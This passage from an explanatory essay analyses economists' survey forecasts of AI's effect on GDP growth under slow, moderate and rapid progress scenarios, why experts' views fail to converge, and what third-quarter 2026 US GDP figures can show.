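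Only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for experience and continent, which lowered several of the growth forecasts.

Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do at the end of 2030 and estimated the probability that a panel of experts would choose each as the best match. An ability counted only if an AI system could do the work at least as cheaply and reliably as a human professional, whether or not anyone used the system.

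| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | Better than every freelance engineer |
| Research | Good literature reviews, few new solutions to hard problems | Fast improvements with human assistants | Years of research done in days to months |
| Robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, with some help | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Do so in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |
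| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Economists' median GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% a year | 2.6% a year | 3.3% a year |

The economists gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid progress, but their median forecast of GDP growth over the same years was only 2.5 percent a year. These forecasts are arithmetically consistent, though the researchers call this an apparent tension, because weighting the three growth rates in the table by their probabilities also gives 2.5 percent. The economists expect capable AI to change growth very little. In their forecasts, going from slow to rapid progress adds 1.3 percentage points a year, which makes GDP about 6.5 percent higher after five years. Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario has a larger effect.

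Slow diffusion explains much of this. In the same survey, the median economist expects AI to assist with 10 percent of working hours in 2030, and only 24 percent if progress is rapid. In their written explanations, economists most often cited how long electricity, cars and personal computers took to be adopted. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some also doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

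The forecasts for 2045 to 2049 leave much more time for adoption, but they remain close to the historical record. The economists' median is still 2.5 percent a year, rising to 3.5 percent if AI progress by 2030 is rapid. The rapid-progress median was 4.0 percent before the researchers adjusted the weights. The US economy would be 25 percent larger in 2050 under the rapid-progress forecast than under the other. For rapid progress, superforecasters gave 4.0 percent, the public 4.5 percent and AI specialists 5.3 percent. Economists put the chance of growth above 7 percent at about one in ten, even after 15 years with AI that outperforms people at most cognitive and physical work.

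The survey may have pushed participants towards the trend, because the page where they entered their forecasts prominently displayed past growth. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have relied on it too much.

### What the experts disagree about

The researchers also asked whether experts differ mainly over how capable AI will become or over what capable AI will do to the economy. To answer this they split up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread:

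total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

They combined slow and moderate progress into one scenario, kept rapid progress as another, and divided each part between each forecaster's own uncertainty and disagreement among forecasters. The table gives the shares for economists' forecasts of GDP growth to 2030.

| | Each forecaster's own uncertainty | Differences among forecasters |
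|---|---|---|
| Growth if the scenario is known | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Not knowing which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in the forecasts comes from the uncertainty that individual forecasters report. Disagreement between forecasters about growth in a given scenario accounts for 16.1 percent of the spread, and disagreement about which scenario will occur accounts for 0.3 percent. The shares for 2050 are similar. The researchers conclude that economists disagree mainly about the economic effects of AI.

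Cunningham had concluded the opposite from the published forecasts he collected, writing that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Those forecasts do assume very different AI. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent comes from an economy in which machines can do all work, whereas Acemoglu assumes AI affects 4.6 percent of tasks. In *Taking AGI Literally* (2026), Cunningham adds that he had not really asked himself what would happen if computers could do everything people do, and that in that case "things would go bananas".

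The variance calculation is weaker evidence against him than it looks, because the 0.3 percent depends on how much growth people expect from rapid progress. Suppose one forecaster gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and another gives it 50 percent. If both expect growth of 3.3 percent with rapid progress and 2.3 percent without it, their overall forecasts are 2.4 and 2.8 percent. If both instead expected 15 percent growth with rapid progress, their forecasts would be 3.6 and 8.7 percent. Disagreement about capabilities looks unimportant in the survey partly because nearly all respondents expect capabilities to have little effect on growth.

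The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the 2030 growth forecast covers 2025 to 2029, when AI might not yet have those abilities. The 2050 forecasts don't have this problem. The researchers also note that each scenario combines thinking and robotics, so two people who chose the same one may have imagined different AI. They think this had a limited effect because most participants who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, expecting faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

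Both readings can be right about different groups. Cunningham compares economists with AI company staff, whose forecasts include growth of 30 percent a year, while the survey mostly shows how economists differ from one another. But the survey is evidence against the stronger claim that economists would forecast explosive growth if they believed in powerful AI. When they assumed rapid progress, they still forecast growth of 3.3 to 3.5 percent. Moll and Imas similarly expect the explosion in capabilities to continue, but forecast growth of only 4 to 5 percent.

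### The scenarios in December 2026

AI has already surpassed part of the survey's slow scenario, four years before the date the scenario describes. In that scenario, AI rarely solves difficult problems in new ways, and people still make almost all breakthroughs. That is no longer true of mathematics, where AI has recently resolved many well-known open problems. Those results fit the rapid scenario's research timelines better than the moderate one's.

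In software, AI agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which matches or exceeds the slow scenario and may be close to the moderate one. Laboratory science is further behind, since researchers report growing backlogs of untested hypotheses. AI still judges research proposals worse than people do, which matters for the rapid scenario because it includes autonomous AI researchers and chief executives. Robotics fits the slow scenario best, since the public evidence on household robots comes largely from demonstrations. A panel choosing one scenario today might well pick the slow one because of robots, although that scenario's description of research is out of date.

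By the economists' own estimates, though, this news would hardly change their growth forecast. If they ruled out slow progress and kept the relative odds of the other two scenarios, the forecast would rise from 2.5 to about 2.8 percent. If they were certain of rapid progress, it would be 3.3 percent. The researchers' separate expert panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability than respondents to the main survey did, but its economic forecasts were hardly different.

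### Why argument doesn't settle it

Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the forecasts of 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts would converge after they heard each other's arguments. One question was how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. Participants shared their reasoning and could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers.

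The median superforecaster's estimate fell from 5 percent at the start to 2.5 percent at the end. The median AI expert's estimate stayed at 25 percent, so the ratio between them grew from five to ten.

The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive exercise with 22 participants who disagreed about AI, in case people had not engaged enough with the arguments. Each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's main arguments to that side's satisfaction, but their forecasts still did not converge.

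The Asterisk essay, published in August 2026 by a sceptic of explosive growth, attributes the disagreement over such growth to weak arguments and different starting beliefs. Jones and Tonetti's simulations, for example, show growth accelerating towards infinity under some assumptions and continuing as usual under others, so both sides can read them without changing their minds. People's starting beliefs come from a lifetime of evidence that mostly has nothing to do with AI.

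Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by how much more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an argument is twice as likely to look convincing in a world heading for explosive growth as in one that isn't. Someone who starts by giving explosive growth a 5 percent chance should then move to 9.5 percent, and someone who starts at 25 percent should move to 40 percent. Evidence 100 times as likely in the first world would move them to 84 and 97 percent, and they would nearly agree.

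Unless the change in the median was chance, the two groups must have differed in how they judged the same arguments as well as in their starting beliefs. If they had judged the arguments equally strong, both would have moved in the same direction, but the superforecasters roughly halved their odds while the AI experts kept theirs. Someone who trusts the 2 percent trend may take "growth has never done this" as strong evidence, while someone who starts from Kremer's long record may think it describes the wrong period.

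Moll and Imas suggest that AI company staff may use a different starting point because they extrapolate from their immediate surroundings, where change is very fast, to the rest of the economy. By the same reasoning, economists who have spent their careers studying a steady series may be too slow to notice a break in it.

### What 4.3 percent can show

Actual growth would be stronger evidence than any of these arguments. US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts. An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year. Output rose by about 1.1 percent during the quarter.

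Growth varies a great deal from quarter to quarter. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts growth of 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 4 percent in the second and 0.2 percent in the fourth. The BEA's figures for the four quarters to September 2026 combine to growth of about 2.2 percent over the year, which matches the old trend.

Growth estimates also get revised. The BEA's first estimate of third-quarter growth was 3.4 percent. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.5 percent, and a month later its *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) raised that to 2.2 percent. Revisions of this size are larger than the whole effect of AI in many forecasts.

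AI investment contributed to the third quarter's growth. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reports a first estimate in which investment in information processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 percent and investment in software at 9.6 percent. Consumer spending also grew strongly. Private domestic demand grew at 5.8 percent after revision, according to Chinn (2026) in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, but an early estimate for the next quarter has both private domestic demand and GDP growing at 2.9 percent.

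Much of the equipment comes from abroad, however, and GDP counts only what the country produces. If a company builds a data centre for $1 billion and $600 million of that pays for imported servers, investment rises by $1 billion but GDP rises by only $400 million, because imports are subtracted. In *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, Rainey (2026) notes that surging imports of goods such as computer chips weighed on growth. In a Chinese news report on the revised figures, *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*, 牛 (2026) writes that trade took 3.21 percentage points off the growth rate. Not all of that was AI equipment, but forecasters who credit AI with the entire rise in investment overstate its contribution to GDP.

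Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together invested about $448 billion in 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. If that doubled in 2026, in line with the forecasts Wachter and Wachter report for the largest technology firms, the increase would equal about 1.4 percent of US GDP before subtracting imports. To add as much to growth in 2027, the five companies would have to raise spending by about another $450 billion. If they kept spending at the 2026 level, they would still build as many data centres, but their investment would add nothing to growth.

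The quarter's growth therefore gives little information about whether AI makes its users more productive, which is what most forecasts are about. It also does not settle whether overall growth has left its trend. Suppose quarterly growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Growth of 4.3 percent is then 1.7 times as likely if the average is 3.3 percent, the economists' forecast for rapid progress, as if it is still 2 percent. But the growth rates for all four quarters to September 2026, taken together, are 1.8 times as likely if the average is 2 percent as if it is 3.3 percent.

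At that level of noise, it would take about three and a half years of data to reach odds of 19 to 1 between those two averages. Growth of 15 percent would stand out within a quarter or two, unless it was a rebound from a slump like the one in 2020. GDP figures can therefore show that a forecast of explosive growth was wrong soon after the forecast date, but they will take much longer to distinguish the historical trend from a moderate AI boom.
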